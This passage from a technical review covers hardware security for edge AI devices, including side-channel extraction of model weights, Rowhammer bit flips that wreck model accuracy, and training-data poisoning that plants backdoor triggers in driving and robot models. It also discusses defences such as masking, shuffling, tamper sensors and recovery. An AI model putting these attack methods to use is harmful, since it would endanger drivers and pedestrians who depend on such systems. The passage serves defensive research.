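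Many smaller devices may be easier to eavesdrop on because they do not encrypt their memory. TrustZone controls which software may access a part of memory, but it does not by itself encrypt what the processor sends to the memory chips. Google's Coral Dev Board, a small computer with an AI accelerator, has no memory encryption, according to TechWiseStream's *Boffins Crack Google's Edge TPU, Exposing AI Model Secrets* (2024). TechWiseStream is an anonymous blog, so this is worth confirming with the manufacturer. Embedded boards often have soldered memory chips instead of plug-in modules, which makes it harder to insert an interposer but does not change the data on the wires.

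Tesla's Hardware 4 decrypts the weights only inside the accelerator, so an eavesdropper on the external memory would see encrypted weights, as long as the key also stays inside the chip.

### Weights in the power supply

Running a model has measurable physical effects, even if the model never leaves the chip unencrypted. A processor uses slightly more power when more bits in its registers change, and its radio emissions also vary. Researchers call a recording of either signal a trace.

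Suppose an attacker knows that a weight is either 3 or 5, and that the chip multiplies it by the inputs 1, 2 and 3. In binary, the products of 3 each contain two ones, while the products of 5 contain two, two and four. If the signal is stronger for the third input, the weight is probably 5. A real attack tries every possible weight and looks for the one whose predicted signal correlates best with the measurements. The signal is tiny compared with the noise from the rest of the chip, so the attacker needs many traces.

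Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used this method on NVIDIA's Jetson computers. Collecting the traces took ten days on a Jetson Nano and one day on the newer Orin Nano. Preparation took another day or two, and calculating each weight then took five or six minutes. At five minutes per weight, calculating five million weights would take one computer about 48 years, or a thousand computers about 17 days.

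*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the Orin Nano's tensor cores, circuits that specialise in the multiplications of neural networks. The researchers predicted the signal of a whole group of GPU threads instead of a single thread. They also used the fact that a model applies the same weight to many parts of an image, so one trace contains several clues to that weight. The attack needed far fewer traces, but the researchers made it easier by choosing the inputs and setting three of every four to zero, so that each result depended on a single weight.

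An intact system can leak a model's structure, such as the type and size of each layer, as well as its weights. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) measured signals from the Edge TPU, the accelerator on the Coral board. They ran layers they chose on the same chip and compared the signals with those of the unknown model, one layer at a time. Most attacks on the weights require knowing the structure first.

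In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) targeted the user's data. They held a probe against a Raspberry Pi 5 running a small language model and identified the words the model produced.

| Attack | Target | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano and Orin Nano | Millions | Weights from a version of EfficientNet, an image model |
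| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano | 100,000 to 300,000 on average; 10,000 in the best case | All 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer model |
| *TPUXtract* | Google Edge TPU | New measurements for each possible layer | Structure of models such as ResNet-50, with 99.91 per cent accuracy; no weights |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | 84,524 to train the attack | 97.2 per cent of output words, from a list of 50 |

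The Raspberry Pi result comes from favourable conditions, with the processor running at a fixed speed and the target word always second in the answer. For words not used in training, the attack ranked the correct word in the top 100 of about 128,000 possibilities in 67 per cent of cases, which narrows the search considerably but doesn't identify the word.

Most of these attacks need a probe directly above the chip. *Kraken* also detected emissions from an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, with an antenna 100 centimetres away behind glass. Some of the signals it measured from a distance depended on the model's weights. These results suggest that attacks from a distance may become possible, but they don't show that someone could copy a car's model from the pavement.

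NVIDIA acknowledged the findings of *BarraCUDA* and recommended, as Moxa did for the V2406C, that users prevent physical access.

### Why nobody has copied a whole model this way

*BarraCUDA* considers attacks on moderate-sized models well within reach of a well-funded attacker. Three of its researchers have since co-written a more sceptical study, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*. In it, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) say they know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic, trained model from an edge device. Earlier attacks had recovered small models or the first layers of larger ones, where errors have little chance to accumulate.

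To find out how much of the difficulty lies in the models themselves, they simulated an attacker who can measure the signal without any noise. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten traces to recover a key of AES, the most common encryption method. Models were much harder, even when the attacker wanted only a copy that was about as accurate as the original:

| Target | Layers | Traces needed without noise |
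|---|---|---|
| Simple image model | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The number of traces required grew exponentially with the number of layers, while the total number of weights had little effect. A little noise could multiply the traces required by a hundred. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million traces.

One reason is that a neural network discards information as it processes an input. Thousands of different street scenes may produce similar numbers in the later layers, but the attacker needs varied numbers to tell possible weights apart. Real photographs work better than random inputs because they keep the later layers more active.

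Rounding is the other reason. Many models use 16-bit numbers, which can represent 8 and 8.0078125 but nothing in between. If a running total is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.002 leaves it at 8, so two different weights can produce exactly the same signal, and more measurements cannot tell them apart. But a thief does not need exact values for weights that never change the result. Qaiss and colleagues found that a working approximation requires far fewer traces than an exact copy.

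Their figure of ten million traces is hard to reconcile with *Kraken*, which recovered a first layer from real hardware with a few hundred thousand at most. But that model used 8-bit integers, which avoid the rounding problem, and the attackers chose its inputs. Collecting ten million traces is also not implausible, since a device processing 30 images a second would produce them in just under four days. The exponential growth with depth is a better reason for confidence, although an improved method could overturn it.

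A manufacturer that adapts a public model has less protection than these results suggest. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues point out that LoRA, a common way of adapting large models, changes only a small subset of the weights. A thief therefore needs to extract only those weights and can download the rest.

For now, a thief would do better to go after the key. With the disk key of a UC-1222A, he can make a perfect copy of the model, however many layers it has. The circuit that decrypts the model is also a more promising target for power measurements than the model itself, unless the chip maker has protected that circuit. Engineers have worked on such protection since the 1990s. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021) observe in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* that keys are also easier to replace regularly than model weights. Regular replacement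 limits how many traces an attacker can collect for any one key.

### Masking

The two main defences for the model itself also come from cryptography. Masking splits each secret into random parts. To hide the number 13 (1101 in binary), the chip picks a random number, such as 6 (0110), and combines the two bit by bit to get 11 (1011). It then calculates with 6 and 11 separately. It picks a new random number each time, so neither part alone reveals anything about 13, and the attacker has to combine measurements of both.

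The chip now has to do every calculation on both parts, and some steps become much more complicated. *MaskedNet* (2019), an early design, needed 7,248 clock cycles for one run instead of 3,192. Splitting secrets into more parts makes the attack even harder, but *Double Strike* (2026) reports that the overhead grows with the square of the number of parts.

Dubey and colleagues built a masked version of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has three hidden layers of about 1,010 nodes and single-bit weights. The masked design's circuit area multiplied by its running time was 5.4 times that of the unprotected design, or 4.7 times with a faster adder. A basic power analysis of millions of traces found no leak.

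They also tried an adder that halved the overhead again, but its leakage became measurable after 270,000 traces, which an attacker who has the device could collect. *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* describes a more recent masked accelerator, fabricated as a chip, that needs 64 per cent more area and has an energy overhead of 5.5 times. That might be acceptable in a car but probably not in a battery-powered sensor.

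### Shuffling and spare weights

Shuffling randomizes the order of the calculations. The signal is still there, but the attacker no longer knows which moment belongs to which weight. If a calculation can fall at any of *N* moments, the attacker needs about *N*² times as many traces, which in theory is about a million times as many for a layer with 1,010 nodes. When Dubey and colleagues added shuffling to their masked design, even an analysis that combined both parts found no leak in three million traces.

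Shuffling adds much less overhead than masking if the chip has special hardware for it. *BlackJack* (2023) added 0.56 per cent to the running time and 2.46 per cent to the area of a small Arm chip. In *PermuteV*, Narkthong and Xu (2025) report a negligible delay for a processor that shuffles the repetitions of a loop, whereas an earlier design that shuffled individual instructions was 13.7 to 41.8 per cent slower. They tested the multiplication step that neural networks repeat millions of times, not a complete model.

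Some low-overhead defences have failed. In January 2026, *Double Strike* broke one that randomly leaves out less important calculations, which saves work and also makes the traces harder to line up.

All these defences require a new chip or changes to an existing one, so they cannot protect devices already in use. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that works on an unmodified Edge TPU. The developer trains several versions of each layer, with different weights but nearly the same accuracy, and the device picks one version of each layer at random for every run. With three versions of each of ten layers, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

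Accuracy changed by less than one per cent, and for most of the network the leak fell below the level that the standard statistical test can detect. But the Edge TPU cannot skip a calculation, so for the layers that process images it has to run every version and discard all results but one. Model size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions, so three versions could increase a running time of 20 milliseconds to around 60. A thief also needs to recover only one version of each layer to have a working model.

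## What should happen when tampering is detected

Masking, key slots and encrypted buses make a break-in slower or more expensive. A device can also detect a break-in and react, for example by erasing its keys before the attacker reaches them. Banks have used such equipment for decades, mostly in guarded computer rooms. It is harder to use in a car, because the device heats up and cools down, mechanics have to open it, and someone may be relying on the AI model to brake when the device detects tampering.

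### Resin, seals and sensors

Tamper resistance makes physical access difficult, for example by casting a circuit board in epoxy resin. Tamper evidence means an attack leaves a visible trace, such as a broken seal. Tamper response means a sensor detects the attack and the device reacts, usually by erasing secrets. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) draw much the same distinctions in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*.

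Resin is simple, but it mostly just delays an attacker. In *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook, Anderson writes that an attacker can scrape it away with a knife and patience. It also hinders repair, since a technician who cannot reach a faulty part has to replace the whole board. A seal costs very little, but somebody has to inspect it. A factory can check the seals on its gateways at every service, but nobody checks a seal inside a private car, and a seal does not deter a thief who keeps the device.

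Early bank security modules powered the key memory through switches on the lid, so opening the lid erased the keys. Later products surround the electronics with a mesh of fine conductors. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a device that detects cutting or drilling by measuring changes in the mesh's capacitance. Such meshes can work very well. Between 2000 and 2005, Anderson and his students put much effort into attacking the IBM 4758, a bank module with a mesh of this kind. They found flaws in its software interface but no way through the hardware.

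The sensors need power even when the device is off. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) notes that the batteries this requires shorten the device's life. Newer enclosures avoid this by deriving a key from the mesh itself, much as an SRAM-based PUF derives one from memory cells. Drilling changes the mesh's capacitance, so the device can no longer reproduce the key. According to *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025), such a device can be switched off completely, which would suit a parked car. But temperature also changes the capacitance, and a device that corrects enough errors to start on a freezing morning may also correct those caused by a small hole.

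### Heat, vibration and repair

Lowering an alarm's threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Anderson considers temperature the worst source of trouble, ahead of vibration, power disturbances and electromagnetic interference. All four occur in cars and presses. Aircraft holds can reach −40 °C, so a module that erases itself when frozen may not survive delivery, and Anderson has bought modules online that arrived dead.

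Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tested an alarm that uses two antennas inside a desktop computer to measure how radio waves travel through the case. A robot pushed a needle 0.3 millimetres thick through each of 250 holes in the lid. With a signal 7 gigahertz wide, the alarm detected every needle. Regulators may not allow a signal that wide, and with 20 megahertz the alarm missed 77.2 per cent of the needles in one test. A programmable reflector inside the case made detection better or worse depending on its setting. The researchers set the alarm threshold at the largest deviation they had measured without a needle, which ruled out false alarms in the test. Years of heat, frost and potholes would probably cause larger deviations, and a threshold above those would miss more needles.

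Even a very reliable tamper alarm can produce more false alarms than real ones in a large fleet. Suppose each of 100,000 cars averages one false alarm per century, and thieves open 50 of the cars' computers a year. The manufacturer then receives about 1,000 false alarms and at most 50 real ones every year. If each alarm permanently erases the keys, at least 20 owners lose their AI system to a false alarm for every thief stopped.

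Repairs also set off tamper alarms. Opening an early bank module to change its batteries erased the keys, and staff had to reload them. Two people were supposed to hold separate parts of the key, but managers often gave both parts to the maintenance engineer to save trouble. A dishonest engineer could also disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. A car workshop would need a similar way to open the computer and restore its keys, and attackers would try to misuse that procedure.

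The response to tampering can be temporary. Thales' *tamper events* describes security modules that halt, record the event and wait for a restart. The owner can also require a recovery secret, kept elsewhere, before the module resumes work. A false alarm then causes a delay instead of the loss of keys, but halting may itself be dangerous if a machine depends on the device.

### Fail-safe and fail-secure

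Withholding an AI model after a failed check is fail-secure, like a door lock that stays closed when the power fails so that a burglar cannot get in by cutting the power. A fail-safe lock opens instead, so that people can leave a burning building. Trzupek, in *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, warns that withholding the model makes sense in an office but can be hazardous in an MRI scanner with a patient inside.

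A press that uses a camera model to watch for hands is dangerous if it runs without the model, but it can usually stop quickly. A car at 100 kilometres an hour takes longer to make safe, and stopping in a motorway lane may be worse than continuing. The right response also depends on the attacker's aim. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends deleting all data and keys if the goal is to prevent theft. But if the attacker is a saboteur, deleting the model that operates the brakes could cause the accident he wants.

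**A check that fails at startup.** Suppose a car's AI computer has a modified kernel when the driver starts it at home. A sensible sequence would be:

1. The measurements do not match, so the TPM withholds the model's key.
2. The computer records the failure and warns the driver.
3. It restarts from a protected backup of its software and repeats the check.
4. If the backup passes, the TPM releases the key and the car works normally.
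5. If the backup fails too, the driver can leave without driver assistance, provided that the brakes and steering have their own computers and these have passed their checks. A car without a human driver stays where it is.

Preventing a stationary vehicle from starting creates no immediate danger on the road, but it can still cause harm if the vehicle is an ambulance or the owner's only way out of a remote place.

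**A check that fails in operation.** DACER, the design in which control units check one another, separates repairing the stored software from restarting the device. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* describes roughly these steps:

1. A protected region finds modified firmware in its control unit.
2. The storage controller immediately restores the last good version. This took 1.3 seconds in the prototype and does not interrupt the unit, which runs from a copy in memory.
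3. The malware is still in that memory. Another control unit notices that the affected one cannot give the expected response, and alerts the car's main computer.
4. The main computer waits for a safe moment, because a car that needs to brake while its brake controller restarts may crash.
5. A restart signal that malware cannot block makes the unit load the restored firmware.

DACER does not specify how the main computer should choose the moment. It suggests that a highly automated car could drive itself to a safe place, while other cars could ask the driver to pull over. Until then, the malware can keep sending false commands. The prototype used six Raspberry Pi computers, so it gives no estimate of how long a real car would have to wait.

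Waiting until the car stops to erase its keys also gives a thief more time. This matters little if he has to take measurements with a probe above the chip, since few people can do that in a moving car. But malware could copy the weights before the car stops. A thief might also put the car on rollers so that it appears to be moving and delays erasing its keys.

| Response | Effect on the model's secrecy | Main danger | Where it fits |
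|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start | The key stays locked | A stranded driver or an idle production line | A failed check at a standstill |
| Reduced safe mode | The device can erase the model if the fallback does not use it | The attacker may also control a fallback on the same computer | Machines with a separate, simpler controller |
| Controlled stop | The model stays in memory until the machine has stopped | Stopping in the wrong place | A press, or a car that can reach a lay-by |
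| Continue with an alarm | The attacker keeps any access already gained | Corrupted decisions | The time before a safe stop, or a process that is more dangerous to interrupt |

### Checking only at safe moments

For the MRI scanner, Trzupek proposes enforcing the check at startup and when releasing a key, but never during a procedure. He would also run checks between procedures to detect later changes, and have the manufacturer define a safe fallback in advance. The equivalent break would be the end of a batch for a press, and the next time it parks for a car. Trzupek works for DigiCert, which sells verification services, and his slides contain no safety tests of the idea.

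The objection is that an attacker can work undisturbed between checks. If a lorry's computer checks itself only at startup and the driver then works for nine hours, a compromise may last almost that long. More frequent checks help, but only if they are good at finding changes. Suppose checks take place every *T* minutes and each independently detects a compromise with probability *p*. A compromise that begins at a random time then lasts on average

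*T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

minutes before a check finds it. With checks every ten minutes, that is 5 minutes for a perfect check but 95 minutes for one that succeeds a tenth of the time. The difference matters for DACER, which saves time by checking only random parts of the firmware.

Much of the conflict disappears if the device checks continuously but delays the drastic response. A car could immediately stop accepting updates and new keys, warn the driver, and restart the affected computer after parking. People would learn of the attack sooner, but a compromised computer may influence the driving for just as long.

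### False alarms as an attack

If a machine shuts down whenever it detects tampering, a saboteur can stop it just by triggering the detector. Oesch and colleagues give the examples of an attacker disabling a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment. *Provably safe systems* (2023) acknowledges the same risk for fuses that destroy hardware during an intrusion, but predicts that the fuses would make physical attacks less rewarding.

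An attacker usually has to visit each device to trigger a physical sensor, but may need only a network connection to raise a false software alarm. In DACER, for example, a compromised control unit can make a healthy one appear infected, but only if its own malware has escaped detection. Suppose an attacker controls three of the units doing the checking, and each has a 90 per cent chance of having already been detected. The chance that at least one can still raise a false alarm is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. That alarm might cause the main computer to restart a healthy brake controller. Requiring reports from two units would make false alarms harder to raise, but would also make it easier for compromised units to suppress a genuine one.

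An attacker can also cause a refusal without tampering with any device. In the system that gives ambulances a green light, Nikou and colleagues note that someone could flood the radio channel until the decision comes too late. They did not test this attack, but they show how the log could record the wrong cause. Suppose the ambulance arrives in five seconds and the system accepts evidence up to five seconds old. If the evidence is one second old when the request arrives and the flooded system takes six seconds to decide, the evidence will be seven seconds old by then, and the log will record "stale" evidence instead of a late decision. With an age limit of ten seconds, the log would show the delay.

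Manufacturers can make false alarms less useful to attackers by keeping the response narrow and reversible. A car could lock the model's key without locking the brake controller's keys, then unlock it after an inspection. Oesch and colleagues also want a policy for what a disconnected device may keep doing while nobody can verify it. They list safe containment as an open research question, so manufacturers do not yet have a tested policy to copy.

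### Recovering a device that nobody can visit

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) adds recovery to protection and detection. It is the draft of SP 800-193, a firmware security guide that NIST, the US standards institute, finalized in May 2018. Under the draft, a computer is resilient only if every component it needs to operate, such as its storage controller, has all three abilities.

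A device can recover from its own backup or over a network, and the draft recommends supporting both. A local backup is usually faster and works without a connection. But it may contain the flaw that let the attacker in, so the attacker can break in again after every recovery. DACER could have this problem, because it restores the most recent good version. Rollback protection can also make a backup unusable. If a device accepts only version 6 or later, it will reject a backup of version 5, so the manufacturer must update the backup before raising the minimum.

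Automatic recovery is useful when an attack affects many devices at once. Manual recovery lets an administrator save evidence before the device overwrites it. Some devices require a person to press a button, which prevents malware from starting recovery. An unstaffed pumping station has no operator to press the button, and anyone who reaches it may be an attacker. The draft warns that this method may be unsuitable where physical security is weak.

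The Trusted Computing Group's Cyber Resilient Technologies (CyRes) project develops recovery mechanisms for devices in places such as remote car-charging stations (*Ensuring cyber resilience from the hardware up*, 2025). A protected component called the resilience engine repairs the main software under rules set by an outside authority, such as the manufacturer's server. Latches prevent the main software from changing protected code. If a watchdog counter runs out, the engine can then repair the device.

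*The Lazarus Effect* (2020) mentions a stricter version, the authenticated watchdog timer. It restarts the device unless a signed message from the server postpones the restart, so malware cannot keep itself running by resetting the timer. However, someone who blocks the connection can force restarts. The paper lists preventing attackers from disabling devices as one of the problems earlier designs had left unsolved.

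A device at an unstaffed site therefore needs:

- A backup that its ordinary operating system cannot change. Microchip's *Mutable Code/Data Recovery* notes that this can be a limited program that only installs an update.
- A restart mechanism that malware cannot block.
- A connection through which it can obtain a corrected, signed version.
- New keys, if the attacker may have copied the old ones.

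If the tampering was physical, an engineer also needs to visit the device. *Cyber Resilience for IoT* describes self-recovery as a way to avoid such visits, but restoring software does not remove an interposer from a circuit board or repair a cut mesh.

The technology is still developing. *CARE* (2021) combined secure boot with onboard recovery in an FPGA prototype. The Trusted Computing Group published its CyRes specification in August 2022 and is working on a second version, which will support resilience engines that stay active after startup.

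### Containing the loss of one device

Recovery can restore a captured device, but the attacker still knows whatever they learned from it. Oesch and colleagues advise designers to assume that a well-equipped attacker will extract something, and to limit its value.

Giving each device its own keys is the best-supported measure, because a key copied from one car cannot decrypt another car's files. When products share keys, one theft can affect many of them, as the Boot Guard leaks showed. Separate keys do not protect against firmware flaws that devices share.

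Revoking a stolen identity is well understood. The manufacturer's server stops giving that identity new keys and updates. But someone first has to discover the theft, which is difficult when forged attestation reports look normal. Revocation cannot retrieve stolen weights or reach a car without a connection.

Limiting what a device's credentials can do on the server reduces the damage a thief can cause before anyone discovers the theft. A car's credentials should let it fetch its own updates but not read other cars' data, and no car should be able to sign software for the fleet. Microsoft recommends tying credentials to an approved runtime and to particular actions, which makes stolen credentials less useful for copying data in bulk. Restricting access like this is ordinary good practice, but neither Microsoft nor Oesch and colleagues report testing it on a fleet of edge AI devices.

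Some proposals change the model itself. A hardware-locked model works correctly only with a secret key in the device, but Oesch and colleagues cite an attack that recovered information about such a key from the locked model and its answers. Putting a different fingerprint in each copy could show which device a leaked copy came from, though a thief could still use the model privately.

Giving devices different models is the least tested idea. Attackers would find it harder to use one captured car to develop an image that fools the whole fleet. Developers could vary the training data, the model's structure or its random starting values. However, such images often fool separately trained models too. Suppose 100,000 cars are divided equally among ten models, and an image that fools the captured car's model also fools 60 per cent of the cars running other models. The image would still work on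 64,000 cars. An attacker who bought ten cars at random would on average obtain six or seven of the ten models.

Researchers have trained groups of models to have different weaknesses, but designed them to work together on one device. Oesch and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the method protects a fleet in which each car runs only one of the models. They propose testing this by extracting several models, using them to build attacks, and measuring how often the attacks succeed on other devices as the number of captured devices grows. The manufacturer would also have to train, validate and update every version. A thief who only wants a working model would still need to extract just one.

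## Whether a verified system makes sound decisions

The fifth premise is that verified software and an unaltered model yield uncorrupted decisions. It would need defending even if nobody could break the hardware, because a startup check examines software, while a pedestrian's safety depends on what the car does. It is easy to confuse three claims about the car that looks for pedestrians:

- The approved software started when the driver switched the car on.
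- The approved model computed this result from the frame it received.
- The result is right, and the road ahead really is empty.

Startup measurements help verify which software a system loaded, and a proof of execution helps verify that it ran the expected model. Trusted hardware cannot certify that the model is right when it reports an empty road. Even a correct result is useless if somebody changes it before it reaches the brakes.

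### Approved software under an attacker's control

A program with a valid signature can still contain a flaw that lets an attacker take it over while it runs. Kayondo, You and colleagues (2026), in *SECV*, review five sets of attacks on production cars from Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Jeep and Tesla, published between 2015 and 2024. In each case, researchers broke into the computer that handles the car's outside connections. From there they sent messages into the internal network that links the brakes, steering and engine.

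In the 2019 BMW attack, researchers got in through a memory error in browser software. They then gained full control of the computer by exploiting a gap between a check and the use of its result, and sent commands that the gateway to the internal network failed to block. An attack like this can succeed even when all of the computer's startup measurements are correct.

An attacker with this much control can raise the braking threshold in memory, or change the weights after the device has loaded and checked them, without altering the stored model.

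### Weights that change in memory

Some attackers can change a model's weights without taking over the operating system. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. If a program activates the same rows often enough, charge leaks from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. This can change the weights in memory but not the model file in storage, which still matches the hash taken at startup.

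An attacker can ruin a model by flipping very few bits if they are well chosen. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack on the image model ResNet-18 in which flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent. *BitFlipScope* (2025) recounts experiments on 11 model designs, where 2 to 24 flips were enough. MobileNet V2, a model for small devices, lost more than 75 per cent of its accuracy after two flips.

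Most bit-flip attacks require the exact weights, some test data and control over particular bits. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that requires none of these, because the attacker needs to know only the model's structure.

Compression can leave a model with a few numbers that an attacker can change drastically by flipping a single bit. Edge devices often store weights as 8-bit integers to save memory, but keep some numbers, such as the constants added in each layer, at 32 bits. Flipping bit *k* of an integer changes the value it represents by *s* × 2ᵏ, where *s* is the step size. With a step of 0.01, a flip changes an 8-bit weight by at most 1.28. A 32-bit constant might have a step of only 0.0001, but flipping its highest bit changes it by about 215,000. In ResNet18, one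 random flip among the high-precision numbers reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median loss from a flip among the 8-bit weights was zero.

Since almost any bit in these numbers will do, the attacker can succeed even on memory that rarely flips. Suppose each bit is flippable with probability *p*, the attacker has tested *m* pages of memory, and each page of the model he aims at contains *b* useful bits. The chance that he can flip at least one is

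*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*mb*)

One gibibyte of memory has 262,144 pages of 4 kibibytes. If one bit in 100 million can be flipped, an attacker who needs to flip a bit at one particular position in a page has a 0.26 per cent chance of finding a suitable page. If flipping any of about 1,130 bits in the page would work, the chance is 95 per cent.

Abumandour and colleagues also carried out the attack on a real Intel server using DDR4 memory with the standard protection against Rowhammer. The attack took 24 to 32 seconds. The table shows some of the results.

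| Model and task | Average number of flips | Accuracy before | Median accuracy after | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, objects in small images | 13.9 | 95.9% | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| ResNet50, same task | 10.0 | 96.1% | 13.4% | 11.2% |
| MobileNetV1, whether a person is in the picture | 5.3 | 85.4% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| DS-CNN, spoken commands | 2.4 | 92.0% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, multiple-choice questions | 128.5 | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

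About five bit flips made a person detector no better than random guessing. The kernel, drivers and AI software were up to date and uncompromised, so a software check would have found nothing wrong.

The attacker must run his own program on the same computer. A factory gateway that hosts applications from several suppliers may allow this, but a camera that runs only its maker's software should not. The paper lists edge devices among the possible targets, but the experiments used a server. A factory would soon notice an inspection camera giving random answers, but a car might crash before anyone noticed. Other bit-flip attacks make a model fail only on chosen inputs, which would be harder to detect.

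Graphics processors have the same weakness. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory. The attack reduced model accuracy by up to 80 per cent. NVIDIA recommends error-correcting memory, which repairs single wrong bits. *GPUThor* (2026) reports up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks and concludes that error correction is not a secure defence. Both studies concern graphics-card memory, so their figures may not apply to NVIDIA's Jetson computers, which use a different type.

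Rahaman and colleagues propose circuits inside the accelerator that record statistics for each layer, such as the share of zeros in its output. A small classifier compares these statistics with those from normal operation. The classifier detected attacks with up to 98 per cent accuracy on image models and 74 to 95 per cent on language models. The design can then reset suspicious weights to more typical values, which restored image models almost completely and language models partly.

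The circuits would need an estimated 4 per cent more chip area at most, and would make each run about 10 per cent longer. A 20-millisecond run would take 22 milliseconds, and a car at 100 kilometres an hour would travel about six centimetres in the extra time. False alarms could be a bigger problem than delay. At 30 frames a second, one false alarm per 10,000 frames would mean one about every five and a half minutes.

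The results of Abumandour and colleagues suggest a less demanding precaution for existing devices, which is to compare only a model's high-precision numbers with a protected copy. In the image models the team tested, these numbers make up less than a tenth of the bits, so a device could check them far more often than the whole model. This would not stop attacks on individual 8-bit weights.

### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

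An attacker with deeper access can make more precise changes. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) announced a demonstration by the security company and NVIDIA on 29 October 2026. It concerned an intruder who compromises the infrastructure under a model and uses it to affect the model's reasoning, undetected by ordinary security tools.

Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) explains that software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices all control a running model. An attacker could get in through any of them, and the host computer is the easiest target. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls the result an "integrity gap" between the file that passed verification and the memory contents that produce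 the answers.

In *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) describes two tests. In one, researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

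The demonstration involved data-centre equipment, and Lyngaas (2026) reported it as a danger to chatbot users in the CNN article *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The demonstration does not show that anyone has done the same to a car or a factory computer. Eclypsium also sells products that protect such infrastructure, although two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, according to 何.

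NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protection blocks this kind of attack. That may well be true in a data centre that uses the protection. Microsoft similarly says that in edge AI, a privileged host may be able to change decrypted weights unless protected memory covers the whole path, including the accelerator. The Jetson Orin cannot meet that condition because it has no GPU TEE.

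### Backdoors in approved models

A model can also be faulty before the manufacturer signs it. An attacker who can add examples to the training data can train the model to take a wrong action when a trigger appears, such as a particular mark on a wall.

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a backdoor attack on models that interpret driving scenes from images and text. The triggers were graffiti in the scene and text in another language. The attack poisoned 2.5, 5 or 10 per cent of the training data. On average, it succeeded 86.67 per cent of the time on the smaller model, with a false positive rate of 0.19 per cent. On the larger model, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time with no false positives. Road tests without the trigger would therefore be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

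A backdoor can also affect a component that was trained on clean data. *BadDreamer* (2026) concerns a driving system in which one component predicts how the scene will develop and another plans the car's actions. The researchers poisoned only the prediction model. When the trigger appeared, that model removed a rider from its predicted scene, and the planner then chose an unsafe action because the road seemed clear. Without the trigger, the predicted video and planned actions were comparable in quality to those of a clean model. A manufacturer that carefully checks the planner's training data but buys the prediction model from a supplier could miss the backdoor. The planned actions did not control a car, so the experiment does not measure how often a vehicle would hit someone.

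Robots may be easier to poison. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), the attackers altered 1 per cent of the demonstrations used to train robot-control models. A trigger then made the robot perform the attackers' chosen task 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.5 per cent for the strongest earlier method. On long tasks, the new method succeeded 68.6 per cent of the time.

Provenance can show which company trained the model and on which data, but the poisoned examples may be part of the approved data. Finding the backdoor then depends mainly on testing the model's behaviour. Oesch and colleagues suggest sending devices "canaries", test inputs with known correct answers. They acknowledge that no finite set of canaries can rule out an untested trigger, and that a compromised device might recognise them and answer correctly.

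Some backdoors are designed to evade such tests. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a robot model that fails only when the robot starts in a particular pose and its camera images contain an almost invisible pattern. In the poisoned training runs, 58 per cent of the frames had both the pose and the pattern, paired with a wrong action. The rest had only the pose or part of the pattern, paired with the correct action, so the model learned to ignore either one alone. If a tester had 1,000 candidate poses and 1,000 candidate patterns, testing them separately would take 2,000 trials and miss the backdoor, while testing every combination would take a million.

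### A genuine model and a false scene

Even a carefully trained model can give a wrong answer if its input is false. Sen and Dasgupta list altered traffic signs, spoofed sensor readings and manipulated industrial signals among the threats to edge AI. None of these three requires access to the model. False GPS signals disrupted navigation on the MSC Antonia, a real case of sensor deception, though it did not involve an AI model.

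An attacker can deceive a sensor in several ways:

- He can put stickers on a stop sign so that the model misreads it. The camera works properly and records what is in front of it.
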